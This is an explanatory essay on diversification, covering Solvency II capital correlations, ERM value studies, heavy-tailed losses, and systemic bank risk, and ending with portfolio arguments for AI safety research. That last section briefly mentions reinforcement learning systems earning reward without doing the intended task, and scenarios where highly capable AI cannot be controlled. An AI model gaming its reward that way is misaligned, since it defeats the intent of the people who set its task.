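An insurer that uses the standard formula first calculates a capital charge for each of five kinds of risk: market movements, defaults by companies that owe it money, life insurance, health insurance and other (non-life) insurance. It then combines them:

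total = √(sum over all i and j of correlationᵢⱼ × chargeᵢ × chargeⱼ)

The sum includes each risk paired with itself, at a correlation of 1. This is the variance formula with charges in place of standard deviations. The correlations come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009):

| | Market | Default | Life | Health | Non-life |
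|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Life | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Health | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-life | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an insurer has a charge of €100 million for market risk and €60 million for life insurance risk. The formula gives a combined charge of √(100² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 60) = √16,600, or about €128.8 million. Adding the two charges would give €160 million, so the formula reduces the requirement by about a fifth.

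Suppose the insurer considers new business that would carry a charge of 20 by itself. If the business adds to market risk, raising the market risk charge to 120, the total charge rises by 18.1. If it is non-life insurance, the total rises by only 5.3, because non-life risk has a correlation of 0.25 with market risk and 0 with life risk. The market risk business therefore needs more than three times as much extra capital, although the two look equally risky alone.

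Insurers use the same method to build up each of the five charges from smaller ones. For earthquakes in France, for example, they start with 92 zones, according to the *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024) by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors. Insurers add operational risk, such as failures by staff or computer systems, on top, with no reduction for diversification. They can then subtract an allowance for taxes.

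The result works like COSO's risk appetite, except that the law sets the limit. EIOPA's *European Insurance Overview 2025* (2025) reports that the median insurer in every country held more than 149 percent of its requirement in 2024. An insurer that falls below a second, lower minimum and can't recover within three months must lose its licence, as EIOPA (2025) explains in a note on its statistics.

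### Where the correlations come from

The formula would be exact if losses followed a normal distribution, or one of a family of similarly shaped distributions, and if a single correlation captured how each pair of risks moves together. EIOPA's *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula* (2014) acknowledges that insurers' losses often meet neither condition. Most have lopsided distributions, and some risks that look unrelated in ordinary years produce extreme losses together. The formula also leaves out interactions between risks. For example, customers who live longer than expected cost an insurer more when interest rates are low.

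The regulators' answer was to choose correlations that make the total come out right, even if they differ from the correlations in past data. For two risks X and Y, EIOPA's rule is to pick the correlation that brings this as close to zero as possible, where VaR is the Value-at-Risk:

VaR(X + Y)² − VaR(X)² − VaR(Y)² − 2 × correlation × VaR(X) × VaR(Y)

Suppose the charges are 100 and 60, and a good model of both risks together puts the one-in-200-year loss at 140. The rule then gives a correlation of 0.5, even if the risks' past correlation was 0.2. The numbers in the table are therefore adjustment factors for an average insurer, not measured correlations.

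The correlations are also open to argument. On 30 January 2027, the correlation between falling interest rates and spread risk in the formula for market risk will drop from 0.5 to 0.25. Spread risk is the risk that bonds lose value because investors demand more compensation for holding them. The law firm Ashurst reports that the reason for the change is EIOPA's finding that the largest falls in interest rates had not coincided with the largest rises in spreads. For an insurer with charges of 100 and 60 for these two risks, the change reduces the combined charge from 140 to 128.8, or by 8 percent, even though its holdings stay the same.

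The evidence may well justify the new figure, but a government that wants more investment has a reason to prefer low correlations whatever the data show. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) lists the figure among "capital relief measures", and the Commission hopes insurers will invest the capital they save in the European economy. Another law firm's summary, Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026), mentions the aim of removing "unjustified layers of prudence".

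Insurers can also build their own models, with a supervisor's approval. These can simulate all the risks together and allow for extreme losses that coincide. In a 2024 study, EIOPA compared the models of about a hundred insurers, using figures from the end of 2019, and found that the method of combining risks had very different effects on the capital requirements of companies in the same kind of business. Supervisors could explain most of the outliers by the companies' risks or modelling choices. This is only partly reassuring, because two insurers with the same risks could need different amounts of capital if they modelled them differently. EIOPA does see one advantage in the variety, because insurers with different models are less likely to all behave in the same way.

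### Does it make companies more valuable?

Shareholders can diversify by holding shares in many companies, but they may still benefit when a company pools its own risks. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2015) explain why in *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management*. Steadier results can reduce taxes and the expected costs of financial distress, and can keep a company from having to abandon good investments after a bad year. In their example, an oil company that hedged before prices fell can still afford to drill. Managing risks together should achieve this more cheaply, because a company doesn't pay to hedge risks that already offset each other.

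The best-known test is by Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011), in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*. They studied 117 listed American insurers between 1998 and 2005 (687 yearly observations). They searched company filings and news reports for signs of ERM and found 23 that had adopted it. They measured value by Tobin's Q, here the market value of a company's shares plus its liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. Insurers with ERM had a Q about 20 percent higher than comparable insurers without it. *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2008), an earlier version of the study, had put the difference at about 17 percent.

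An effect of 20 percent is suspiciously large. Half of the observations had a Q between 0.97 and 1.14, so a 20 percent increase would take an insurer from the middle of the sample well into the top quarter. The median insurer had liabilities about three times the market value of its shares. If its liabilities and book assets stayed the same, a 20 percent higher Q would mean its shares were worth about 80 percent more. Better coordination of hedging and insurance could hardly raise the share value that much by itself.

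Another possible explanation for the adopters' higher value is that better-run companies adopt ERM and would have been worth more anyway. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2010) report in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* that adopters tended to be larger than other companies, to have less debt and to have more of their shares held by institutions such as pension funds.

Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by estimating two equations together, one for a company's value and one for its decision to adopt ERM. This method is most convincing when a factor affects adoption but has no separate effect on value. They included institutional ownership only in the adoption equation, but institutions may also pick well-run companies or press managers to improve, so part of the apparent benefit of ERM could come from better management. With only 23 adopters, a few unusually successful companies could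 also strongly affect the results.

*The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* used a finer, five-point measure of how mature a company's ERM was, with data from 2006 to 2011. Companies at the mature levels had a Tobin's Q about 25 percent higher than those at lower levels. Top executives' involvement was among the aspects of ERM most closely linked to value. That fits the theory, but attentive executives probably improve many other things too.

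Eckles and colleagues studied risk instead of value. Insurers' share prices fluctuated less after they adopted enterprise risk management (ERM), the reduction grew over time, and operating profit per unit of risk increased. Comparing each insurer with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences in quality between insurers, but it doesn't rule out that a new management team introduced ERM and cut risks in other ways in the same few years.

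They also cite Beasley, Pagach and Warr (2008), who examined 120 announcements of chief risk officer appointments between 1992 and 2003 and found no significant average movement in share prices. If investors had thought that ERM would add 20 percent to a company's value, prices should have jumped. The test is imperfect, because investors may have expected the appointment, and a new officer doesn't always mean a new approach. Still, selection could explain most of the 20 percent. The evidence that ERM reduces volatility is somewhat better, and a modest increase in value would be consistent with all of these results.

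### Scoring tables and false precision

Many organisations that practise risk management never calculate their total risk. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for probability and again for impact, multiply the two scores, and deal with the risks that have the highest results. Critics object that the scores look like measurements but aren't, and that listing them separately hides how the risks depend on one another, which the portfolio approach is supposed to reveal.

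An example illustrates both objections. Suppose a probability score of 2 means 5 percent and a score of 5 means 90 percent, while impact scores of 3 and 5 mean $1 million and $100 million. A 90 percent chance of losing $1 million scores 15, and a 5 percent chance of losing $100 million scores 10. The expected losses are $0.9 million and $5 million, so the table ranks the two risks in the wrong order.

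Suppose ten projects each have a 10 percent chance of a $10 million overrun. Their risk scores are the same whether the overruns are independent or all caused by the price of steel, but the chance of losing $50 million or more is about 0.16 percent if they are independent and 10 percent if steel is the common cause.

Defenders of scoring see it as a starting point. Kähkönen and Artto report that it is easy to remember and use, and that companies that try it usually understand their risks better afterwards. Many then want a proper database and estimates in money. COSO likewise says that ERM is more than a list of risks. This defence is fair if the organisation does move beyond scoring, but one that stops there may mistake a ranking of its risks for a portfolio view.

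Replacing the scores with a formula doesn't remove false precision either. Regulators deal with this partly by making each insurer compare its own risks with the standard formula's assumptions and tell its supervisor about any significant difference. Some risks stay outside the formula. *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) states that risks which are hard to quantify or slow to appear, such as climate change, fit better in each insurer's assessment of its own risks.

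A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with other plausible correlations. For charges of 100 and 60, a correlation of 0 gives a total of 117 and a correlation of 0.5 gives 140. A board that saw only 128.8 might not think to ask whether the company could afford 140.

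## The case that spreading risk can make things worse

The formulas for adding up risks assume that losses have a finite variance and that correlations stay roughly constant. They also cover only one holder of risk at a time. Where these assumptions fail, an insurer or bank that spreads its risks may be in more danger than one that doesn't, or may endanger others.

### Losses with very heavy tails

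In some kinds of catastrophe, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls only slowly as the loss grows. The usual model for this is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, then for any x of at least 1:

P(loss > x) = 1/x^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. At an index of 2, exceeding a threshold ten times as high is a hundred times less likely. At an index of 1 it is ten times less likely, and at 0.5 only about three times.

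When the index is 1 or less, the expected value is infinite. Every loss is still finite, but the rare large ones are big enough that their contributions to the average add up without limit. If the index is 1 and a contract caps each loss at 1,000, the expected loss is 7.9. Raising the cap to a million increases it to 14.8, and every further factor of 1,000 adds another 6.9. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that something as simple as dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 gives an infinite mean. The result has exactly the Pareto distribution with index 1.

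Now suppose an insurer can take either one such loss whole or half of each of two independent ones. At an index of 1, the chance that the average of the two exceeds t is:

1/t + ln(2t − 1)/(2t²)

The first term is the chance that a single loss exceeds t. The second is the amount that splitting adds to that chance, and it is positive at every t above 1. At t = 10, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 10 percent for a single loss and about 11.5 percent for the average of two. The table gives the same comparison, in percent, for other thresholds and indices.

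| Threshold | Index 0.5, one loss | Index 0.5, average of two | Index 1, one loss | Index 1, average of two | Index 2, one loss | Index 2, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7 | 86.6 | 50 | 63.7 | 25 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 43.6 | 10 | 11.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.1 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

At a tail index of 2, splitting a risk makes a small loss more likely and a large one less likely, which is usually what an insurer wants. In *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, Vincent (2026) shows that spreading risk always raises the chance of exceeding thresholds near zero. With heavy enough tails, it raises the chance of exceeding every threshold.

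A heavy-tailed total usually becomes extreme because of one enormous loss. An insurer with half of each of two risks is exposed to twice as many enormous losses, but each has to be twice as large to do the same damage. Doubling the required size divides the probability by 2^α, where α is the index, so the chance of an extreme total changes by a factor of 2/2^α, or 2^(1−α). For n equal parts the factor is n^(1−α), so spreading the risk lowers the chance of an extreme total if α is above 1 and raises it if α is below 1. When α is exactly 1, the two effects cancel for very large losses, which is why the penalty in the table has almost disappeared at a threshold of 100.

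Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, build on a theorem that generalizes this. If independent losses have the same Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less, a weighted average of two or more of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum loss. Anyone who prefers a smaller loss to a larger one should therefore take one loss whole, whatever their tolerance for risk. Samuelson's advice to subdivide a stake is wrong for these losses. The theorem also holds for some losses with mild negative dependence, meaning that they tend to offset each other.

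Insurers that each start with one such loss therefore gain nothing by sharing their losses, and at most they will swap whole losses. They can still gain by passing losses to an outsider who tolerates more risk.

The theorem requires all the losses to have the same distribution. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) dropped that requirement in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*. They proved that spreading across independent Pareto losses still raises Value-at-Risk at every probability level when the tail indices differ, as long as none is above 1. For example, at a probability of 1 percent, a loss with an index of 0.8 has a Value-at-Risk of 316, and one with an index of 0.9 has a Value-at-Risk of 167. A half-and-half mixture must have a Value-at-Risk above their average of about 241, and any mixture of the two has a higher Value-at-Risk than the second loss alone.

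Their proof starts from losses with an index of 1. Raising such a loss to the power 1/α gives a loss with index α, and when α is below 1 this stretches the largest losses most. They show that this stretching never removes the penalty for spreading risk, even if each loss is stretched by a different amount.

An infinite mean alone doesn't guarantee that spreading risk makes things worse, though. Chen, Lin and Wang give the example of the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, and so on. Treated as a loss, it exceeds 3.8 half of the time. A combination of 10 percent of one such loss and 90 percent of another exceeds 3.8 only 41 percent of the time, so spreading helps at that threshold.

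The conclusion reverses for gains. If spreading makes the total more likely to exceed any given threshold, then someone choosing among independent gains with infinite means should spread as widely as possible. Chen and Wang mention as an example the financial returns from some technological innovations, for which one study estimated tail indices below 1.

### Whether real losses are this heavy-tailed

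Chen and Wang collected published estimates of tail indices. The last column of the table gives the factor n^(1−α) for ten equal, independent parts. A figure of 2 means an insurer holding ten parts is twice as likely to suffer a given extreme loss as one holding a single whole loss.

| Kind of loss | Estimated tail index | Effect of a ten-way split on the chance of an extreme loss |
|---|---|---|
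| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.0 to 2.5 times |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.0 to 2.5 times |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.0 times |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.5 times |

The range of estimates for earthquakes is too wide to show whether spreading risk helps. The estimates for operational losses come from more than 40,000 events in eight business lines. Six of the eight indices are below 1, but only two are statistically significantly so. The evidence that spreading risk makes things worse is stronger for nuclear and cyber losses, if those losses are independent. The argument applies less to ordinary investors, because returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean.

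Real losses can't be infinite, since the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this but reply that infinite-mean models fit many datasets better. A modeller can cap losses, but the results may then depend heavily on the size of the cap.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that even when each loss is capped, spreading risk raises the chance of exceeding any threshold up to a certain level. That level is half the cap when the risk is split equally between two losses, and a tenth of the cap when it is split equally among ten. Suppose the tail index is 0.5, the cap is 1,000 and a company has reserves of 100. Taking on one whole loss gives the company a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy, while taking on half of each of two losses gives it a 14.1 percent chance, the same as without a cap.

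Near the cap, the comparison reverses. A single loss has about a 3.2 percent chance of reaching 1,000, but two halves total 1,000 only if both losses reach the cap, which has a 0.1 percent chance. The expected loss is about 62 either way, so a risk-averse party that has to pay the whole loss should still prefer to spread the risk. The company's owners may not, because they lose nothing further once the company is bankrupt.

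So the cap resolves the objection only for those whose breaking point is far below it. An insurer with modest reserves that covers nuclear accidents is in that position, but a government that pays for the damage beyond those reserves probably isn't.

### Value-at-Risk when the expected loss is finite

Chen, Lin and Wang prove that their result can't hold for independent losses with a finite mean, unless the losses are constants. Their proof uses another measure of risk, Expected Shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. Pooling never raises Expected Shortfall. But Expected Shortfall is the average of the Values-at-Risk at all smaller probabilities, so if pooling raised every one of those, it would raise Expected Shortfall too.

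Pooling can still raise Value-at-Risk at the probability a regulator has chosen. Suppose a bond has a 4 percent chance of losing 100 euros and otherwise loses nothing. Its Value-at-Risk at a probability of 5 percent is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5 percent. An investor who instead holds half of each of two such bonds, with independent defaults, has a 7.8 percent chance of at least one default. That is above 5 percent, so the Value-at-Risk of the pair is 50 euros. But pooling lowers Expected Shortfall over the worst 5 percent of outcomes from 80 euros to about 52.

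The problem here lies more with the measure than with diversification. The single bond looks safe only because its loss is just too unlikely for Value-at-Risk to count at the chosen probability. Still, a bank that must hold capital equal to its Value-at-Risk would need less capital if it concentrated its investments. The Swiss solvency test for insurers avoids this by using Expected Shortfall. That works only if losses have a finite mean; otherwise Expected Shortfall may be infinite for every portfolio.

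The problem extends beyond bonds that either default or don't. Degen, Lambrigger and Segers (2009), in *Risk Concentration and Diversification*, considered two independent losses with a tail index of 2. In theory, the reduction in total Value-at-Risk from pooling approaches 29 percent as the chosen probability approaches zero. They found that it can approach this limit extremely slowly. At the probabilities risk managers use, between 5 percent and 0.03 percent, the reduction may be quite different, and pooling can even increase Value-at-Risk. A small change in the chosen probability can be enough to turn a reduction into an increase, or the reverse.

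### Correlations that rise in a crisis

Investors mostly estimate correlations from years without a crisis. In the earlier example of holdings with a correlation of 0.3, each holding's variance of 100 consisted of a shared part of 30 and an individual part of 70. Suppose a crisis doubles the shared shocks but doesn't change the individual ones. The shared variance quadruples to 120, and the correlation between any two holdings rises to 0.63. The standard deviation of a portfolio of ten equal holdings rises from 6.1 to 11.3.

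Each holding in this example responds to a shared shock just as before. But correlation depends on the size of the shocks as well as on the holdings, so an estimate that was accurate for calm years can be wrong for the next year.

Diversification still helps in this crisis. A single holding would have a standard deviation of 13.8, so the ten holdings are safer, though by less than the investor expected. The danger comes from borrowing on the basis of the earlier figure. An investor willing to bear a standard deviation of 10 could have borrowed enough to buy about 1.64 times as much of each holding. In the crisis, that larger portfolio has a standard deviation of 18.5, well above the 13.8 for a single asset held without borrowing.

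Correlation also provides little information about extreme losses, so statisticians use the tail dependence coefficient for those. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (Yuen, Stoev and Cooley, 2020) defines it as the limit of the probability that one holding has one of its worst results, given that another holding has one of its own, as "worst" becomes more and more extreme. In the limit, a coefficient of 0 means that the extremes are unrelated, and a coefficient of 1 means that they always coincide.

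Two pairs of holdings can have the same correlation but very different tail dependence. Both pairs in the table have a correlation of 0.5. The first pair follows a normal distribution, and the second pair follows a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. The figures are the percentage chance that the second holding in a pair has one of its worst days when the first does.

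| Meaning of "worst" | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5 percent of days | 24 | 34 |
| Worst 1 percent of days | 13 | 29 |
| Worst 0.1 percent of days | 5 | 26 |

The chance keeps falling towards zero for the normal pair but levels off at about 25 percent for the other pair. An investor who measured only the correlation would treat the pairs as equally good for diversification, which is one reason European regulators adjust the correlations in the insurers' formula.

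The resulting uncertainty can be large. Under the bounds Yuen and colleagues use, the extreme Value-at-Risk of ten equal losses with a tail index of 2 can be 3.2 to 10 times that of one loss, depending on how far their extremes coincide. They show that reliable information about joint extremes narrows this range considerably, but note that data on extreme portfolio losses are often scarce or non-existent.

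In 2008, during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, an American who had spread money across American, other developed and emerging markets lost more than one who held only American shares. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 37 percent even with dividends included. MSCI's index of developed markets outside North America lost about 43 percent in dollars, and its index of emerging markets lost about 53 percent.

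One bad year doesn't prove that spreading investments across countries was a mistake, and these returns don't measure how much correlations rose. The same returns could have occurred if every market had responded to shared shocks as it always had, but the shock was exceptionally large. Either way, the foreign shares did not hedge the investor against the fall in American shares that year.

### When every bank holds the same mixture

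Diversification can also make each institution safer but raise the chance that they all fail together.

Two banks could each hold one of two independent assets, or each hold half of both. Each asset has a 10 percent chance of failing. The effect of sharing the assets depends on how much a bank can lose before it fails.

| Arrangement | A given bank fails | At least one bank fails | Both banks fail |
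|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Half of each, and losing half is fatal | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Half of each, and only a full loss is fatal | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If losing half its holdings is enough to make a bank fail, sharing makes each bank more likely to fail and a double failure much more likely, because either asset can now bring down both banks. If a bank fails only when it loses everything, sharing makes each bank one-tenth as likely to fail and doesn't change the chance that both fail. Neither case creates a conflict between a bank and its regulator.

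Spreading risk can make each bank safer while making it more likely that both fail. Suppose two banks can invest in two independent assets whose returns follow the same normal distribution, and a bank fails if its return falls below a level that a single asset falls below 10 percent of the time. If each bank holds a different asset, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. A bank that puts half its money in each asset cuts its own chance of failure from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, so both banks will want to do this. But they then hold the same portfolio and fail together, which raises the chance that both fail from 1 percent to 3.5 percent.

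Whether that matters depends on the cost of a double failure. If one failure costs 1 and a double failure costs c, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01c with separate assets and 0.035c with shared ones. Sharing has the lower expected cost as long as a double failure costs less than about 7.2 times as much as a single one. Above that, the regulator should prefer separate assets, even though each bank is then more likely to fail.

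Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied this conflict in model banking systems where the cost rises faster than the number of failures. The expected cost depended largely on how much risk the banks were exposed to and how much their portfolios differed. Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways, which might make the system more stable with less additional capital.

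That seems the best solution when there are enough assets. If the example had four independent assets, one bank could split its money between the first two and the other between the last two. Each bank would then have a 3.5 percent chance of failing, and the chance of both failing would be only 0.12 percent. But in a finite market with many banks, portfolios eventually have to overlap.

In *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems*, Kobayashi (2013) reproduced the result of Beale and colleagues and showed where it stops holding. He compared a system in which each bank holds its own asset with one in which all banks hold the same mixture of all the assets. He assumed that n failures cost n⁴, so two failures cost 16 times as much as one. When returns followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, separate assets were better in systems with fewer than 30 banks.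 When returns were normally distributed, the common mixture was better in systems with more than four banks.

In the example with normal returns, ten banks that all hold the same mixture of ten assets fail with a probability below 0.003 percent. When the mixture fails, all ten banks fail together at a cost of 10,000, but this is so rare that the expected cost is only about 0.25. If each bank holds one asset instead, failures are common and sometimes coincide, and the expected cost is about 12. The conflict found with two banks disappears with ten, but only because the tails are thin and the assets are independent.

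Kobayashi also let the banks lend to each other, so that one failure could cause others. In simulations with five banks and three assets, lending made the best portfolios more alike and more diversified. Once all the banks were linked, identical portfolios were best. He argues that closely linked banks behave like one big bank, which gains from diversification as any single investor does. If some assets are negatively correlated, it can be better still to give the most influential bank assets that do well when the others do badly, so that it helps stop failures from spreading.

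These simulations leave out another way in which similar portfolios do damage. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, describe how a bank in trouble may have to sell its assets quickly, which lowers their prices and hurts every other bank that holds them. If the bank also owes money to another bank with similar assets, both are weak at the same time, the borrower's sales weaken the lender further, and the borrower's default may then cause the lender to fail. They cite evidence that banks with more closely correlated portfolios are much more likely to do business with each other, so this combination is probably common.

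*Systemic risk from investment similarities* uses a small example to separate the effect of similarity from that of diversification. Two funds hold three assets each, and a shock forces one of them to sell everything. If the funds share one asset, the market loses 67 percent of its value. If they share two, it loses 75 percent, although both funds are as diversified as before. In a third version, the second fund moves part of its money into a fourth asset, which the first fund also holds. This makes the second fund more diversified, but the market loses 72 percent instead of 67.

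The effect of diversification also depends on borrowing and fat-tailed shocks. *Quantifying the Impact of Leveraging and Diversification on Systemic Risk* (2013) finds a safe regime, in which better diversification can make up for the extra systemic risk from borrowing, and a risky regime, in which it can't. In *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013) found a similar, sharp switch, in which diversification became harmful once only about 2 percent of the shocks in their networks came from a fat-tailed distribution. If that figure is even roughly right for real banks, full diversification could look safe in decades of ordinary data when it isn't.

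Banks have little reason to stop taking the same risks as each other. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives two explanations. A government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, so each bank has a reason to copy the others. A bank that does so also ignores how this raises the others' risk of a joint failure. A regulator that judges each bank only by its own chance of failure would encourage the copying.

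### Data that would settle the question

To tell whether losses are too heavy-tailed to spread, an insurer has to estimate the tail index. A standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest losses, typically the top 1 to 5 percent. It compares each of them with the smallest in that group, averages the logarithms of the ratios and takes the reciprocal. The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. Distinguishing an index of 0.9 from 1 therefore takes about 310 extreme losses, or more than 6,000 losses overall if these are the top 5 percent. Distinguishing 0.65 from 1 takes only about 13 extreme losses. Chen and Wang warn that the method can give misleading estimates when the tail doesn't follow a power law closely, or when losses close together in time are related.

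The insurer also needs to compare its reserves with the largest possible loss (the cap). If there are ten equal parts and the reserves are less than a tenth of the cap, an index below 1 is a good reason to take fewer risks whole. If the reserves are close to the cap, spreading is still likely to help.

The useful evidence about crisis correlations is how often extreme falls coincide, and it accumulates slowly. Ten years contain about 2,500 trading days, so the worst 1 percent is 25 days. At a correlation of 0.5, the normal pair would share about three of those days and the Student t pair about seven. Chance could easily hide a difference of that size, and crashes tend to cluster, which makes the effective sample even smaller. An investor who can't tell which pair the holdings resemble should at least calculate what happens if they fall together, and borrow no more than would be safe in that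 case.

Past returns are less useful for judging whether diversification endangers a whole banking system. That depends mostly on what each bank holds, how much it can lose before it fails, what the banks owe each other and how much worse several failures are than one. A bank knows its own holdings and how much it can lose, but usually only a supervisor can see the holdings of all the banks. A bank that diversifies sensibly may therefore be unable to tell that its competitors have just bought the same assets.

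## The case for spreading research over different assumptions

Researchers can end up in the same position as those banks. If every team judges by the same evidence and picks the most promising approach, they will all make the same bet, and one wrong assumption can spoil all of their work. Some people in AI safety therefore want the field to spread its effort over several assumptions about what advanced AI will look like, when it will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. Economists and philosophers of science made similar arguments about other kinds of research decades earlier, and their models show more precisely when spreading effort helps.

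### Which assumptions to cover

Krakovna sorts safety research by its assumptions. Perhaps the most important is that future AI systems will resemble present ones. If they do, today's safety problems should recur in a more serious form. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it sometimes finds a way to earn it without doing the intended task. A more capable system of the same kind would presumably find cleverer ways. Researchers who expect this similarity tend to run experiments on existing systems, while those who don't tend to work on theory or on alternative designs that might be safer. In 2017, safety researchers in industry were more inclined to expect this similarity than those at MIRI.

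Researchers also disagree about whether to define an AI's goals explicitly or let it learn them from human feedback, and about whether a single unified system is safer than many separately trained parts that check one another. Designers can combine some of these approaches. In Krakovna's example, they could specify directly that people need breathable air and use more abstract methods for vague concepts such as harm. Air pollution would then count as bad for two reasons, which gives some protection if either the definition or the learning goes wrong.

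MIRI's work was controversial, but Krakovna considered it useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Almost any unpopular project relies on some neglected assumption, though, so a funder still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable and how likely each one is.

### When one success is enough

Suppose a funder needs only one research approach to succeed, and assumption H has a 50 percent chance of being true. Approaches A and B each work 60 percent of the time if H is true, independently of each other, and never work if H is false. Approach C works 40 percent of the time if H is false and never works if H is true.

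| Approaches funded | Chance of success if H holds | Chance of success if H is false | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| A and B | 84% | 0% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Five approaches like A | 99% | 0% | 49.5% |

The weakest approach is the best one to add to A, as in the earlier example with three approaches. Even five approaches that depend on H do slightly worse than A and C together, and adding more of them cannot raise the overall chance above 50 percent.

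The best pair depends on how confident the funder is in H. Judged alone, B is better than C if H is more than 40 percent likely, but C remains the better partner for A until H is 62.5 percent likely. Between those two figures, a funder who ranks the approaches one by one and takes the top two will choose A and B, even though A and C would be better. Above 62.5 percent, the funder should put both grants into approaches that rely on H.

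How completely A and B depend on H also matters. If each still worked 20 percent of the time when H was false, A and B together would succeed 60 percent of the time and A and C only 56 percent. Krakovna allows for something like this, noting that tests on current systems may teach general lessons even if future systems are different. So before funding C because it makes a different assumption, a funder should ask how well A would do if H were false.

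The aim is the highest chance of success, so the argument for spreading research over different assumptions doesn't require a dislike of variance. Critics of the portfolio approach say such a dislike has no place in AI safety.

Advocates of diversification believe that AI safety research has concentrated too heavily on one approach before. In its early years, the field put a very large share of its effort into reinforcement learning, which a few of the first safety researchers considered the most promising route to advanced AI. They encouraged colleagues who worked on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to use reinforcement learning problems because these were more general. Most of the wider machine learning community was working on other kinds of deep learning. By 2022 these looked at least as promising, and safety research on them had started late.

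The example is weaker than it looks, because the early work on reinforcement learning also proved useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a system's answers to provide the reward, became a common way to train language models. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, credits this technique with making several of the company's later safety methods possible. The field may well have put too much effort into reinforcement learning, but ignoring it would probably have been worse.

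### Preparing for several futures

Cotton-Barratt (2017), in a talk to people who wanted to use their time and money to do good, applied similar reasoning to the date at which AI might transform society. The useful work is different for each range of dates:

| Years until transformative AI | Most useful work |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Action by people who already have influence, since there is no time for long training |
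| 10 to 25 | Building careers, networks and academic fields |
| 25 to 60 | Laying solid foundations for technical research and for the governance of AI |
| More than 60 | Building broad institutions that help later generations with whatever problems they face |

He considered three simpler strategies and found problems with each. One was to do only things that are useful whatever the date, but people thinking that generally can miss opportunities that are obvious once they picture a particular scenario. Another was to prepare for the most likely scenario, but that leaves out leverage, meaning how much a year of work would improve the outcome if the scenario came true. The third was to multiply likelihood by leverage and work on whichever scenario scores highest. He saw some merit in this, but leverage falls as more people take the available opportunities.

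To illustrate his last point, suppose a group has four years of work to allocate between two scenarios. The near scenario has a 20 percent chance, and the first year of work on it would do 3 units of good if it happened. The distant scenario has a 50 percent chance, and the first year of work on it would do 1 unit. The expected benefits are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first year should go to the near scenario. But if each further year on the same scenario does half as much good as the one before, the second year should go to the distant one. Spending two years on each scenario produces 1.65 expected units of good, compared with 1.125 from spending all four on the near one.

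Cotton-Barratt proposed that people who share a goal should discuss the probabilities, the leverage and the diminishing returns, and agree on an ideal portfolio. Each person could then ask where the group falls short of it and which gap they are best suited to fill. An individual doesn't have to diversify. He thought most projects should have one main scenario in mind, partly because this forces people to be concrete, but that they should avoid making things worse in other scenarios. For example, if campaigners announced that AI would definitely arrive in five years and it took 25, people would be less likely to listen when it mattered.

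The portfolio also has to change as time passes. By his dates, only about a year of the first scenario is left, so a plan that made sense in 2017 could now be badly out of balance even if nobody had learned anything new.

Anthropic distinguished its scenarios by how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe, instead of by date. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate ones, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

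The company said it aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where safety research can make the most difference, while trying to remain useful in the others. It planned to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to tell how safe a system is. In a pessimistic world the techniques would fail, but repeated failure would be evidence that the problem has no solution, and good tests would help convince others of this. A project in this portfolio can therefore be valuable even if it fails, which the simple calculation with A, B and C leaves out.

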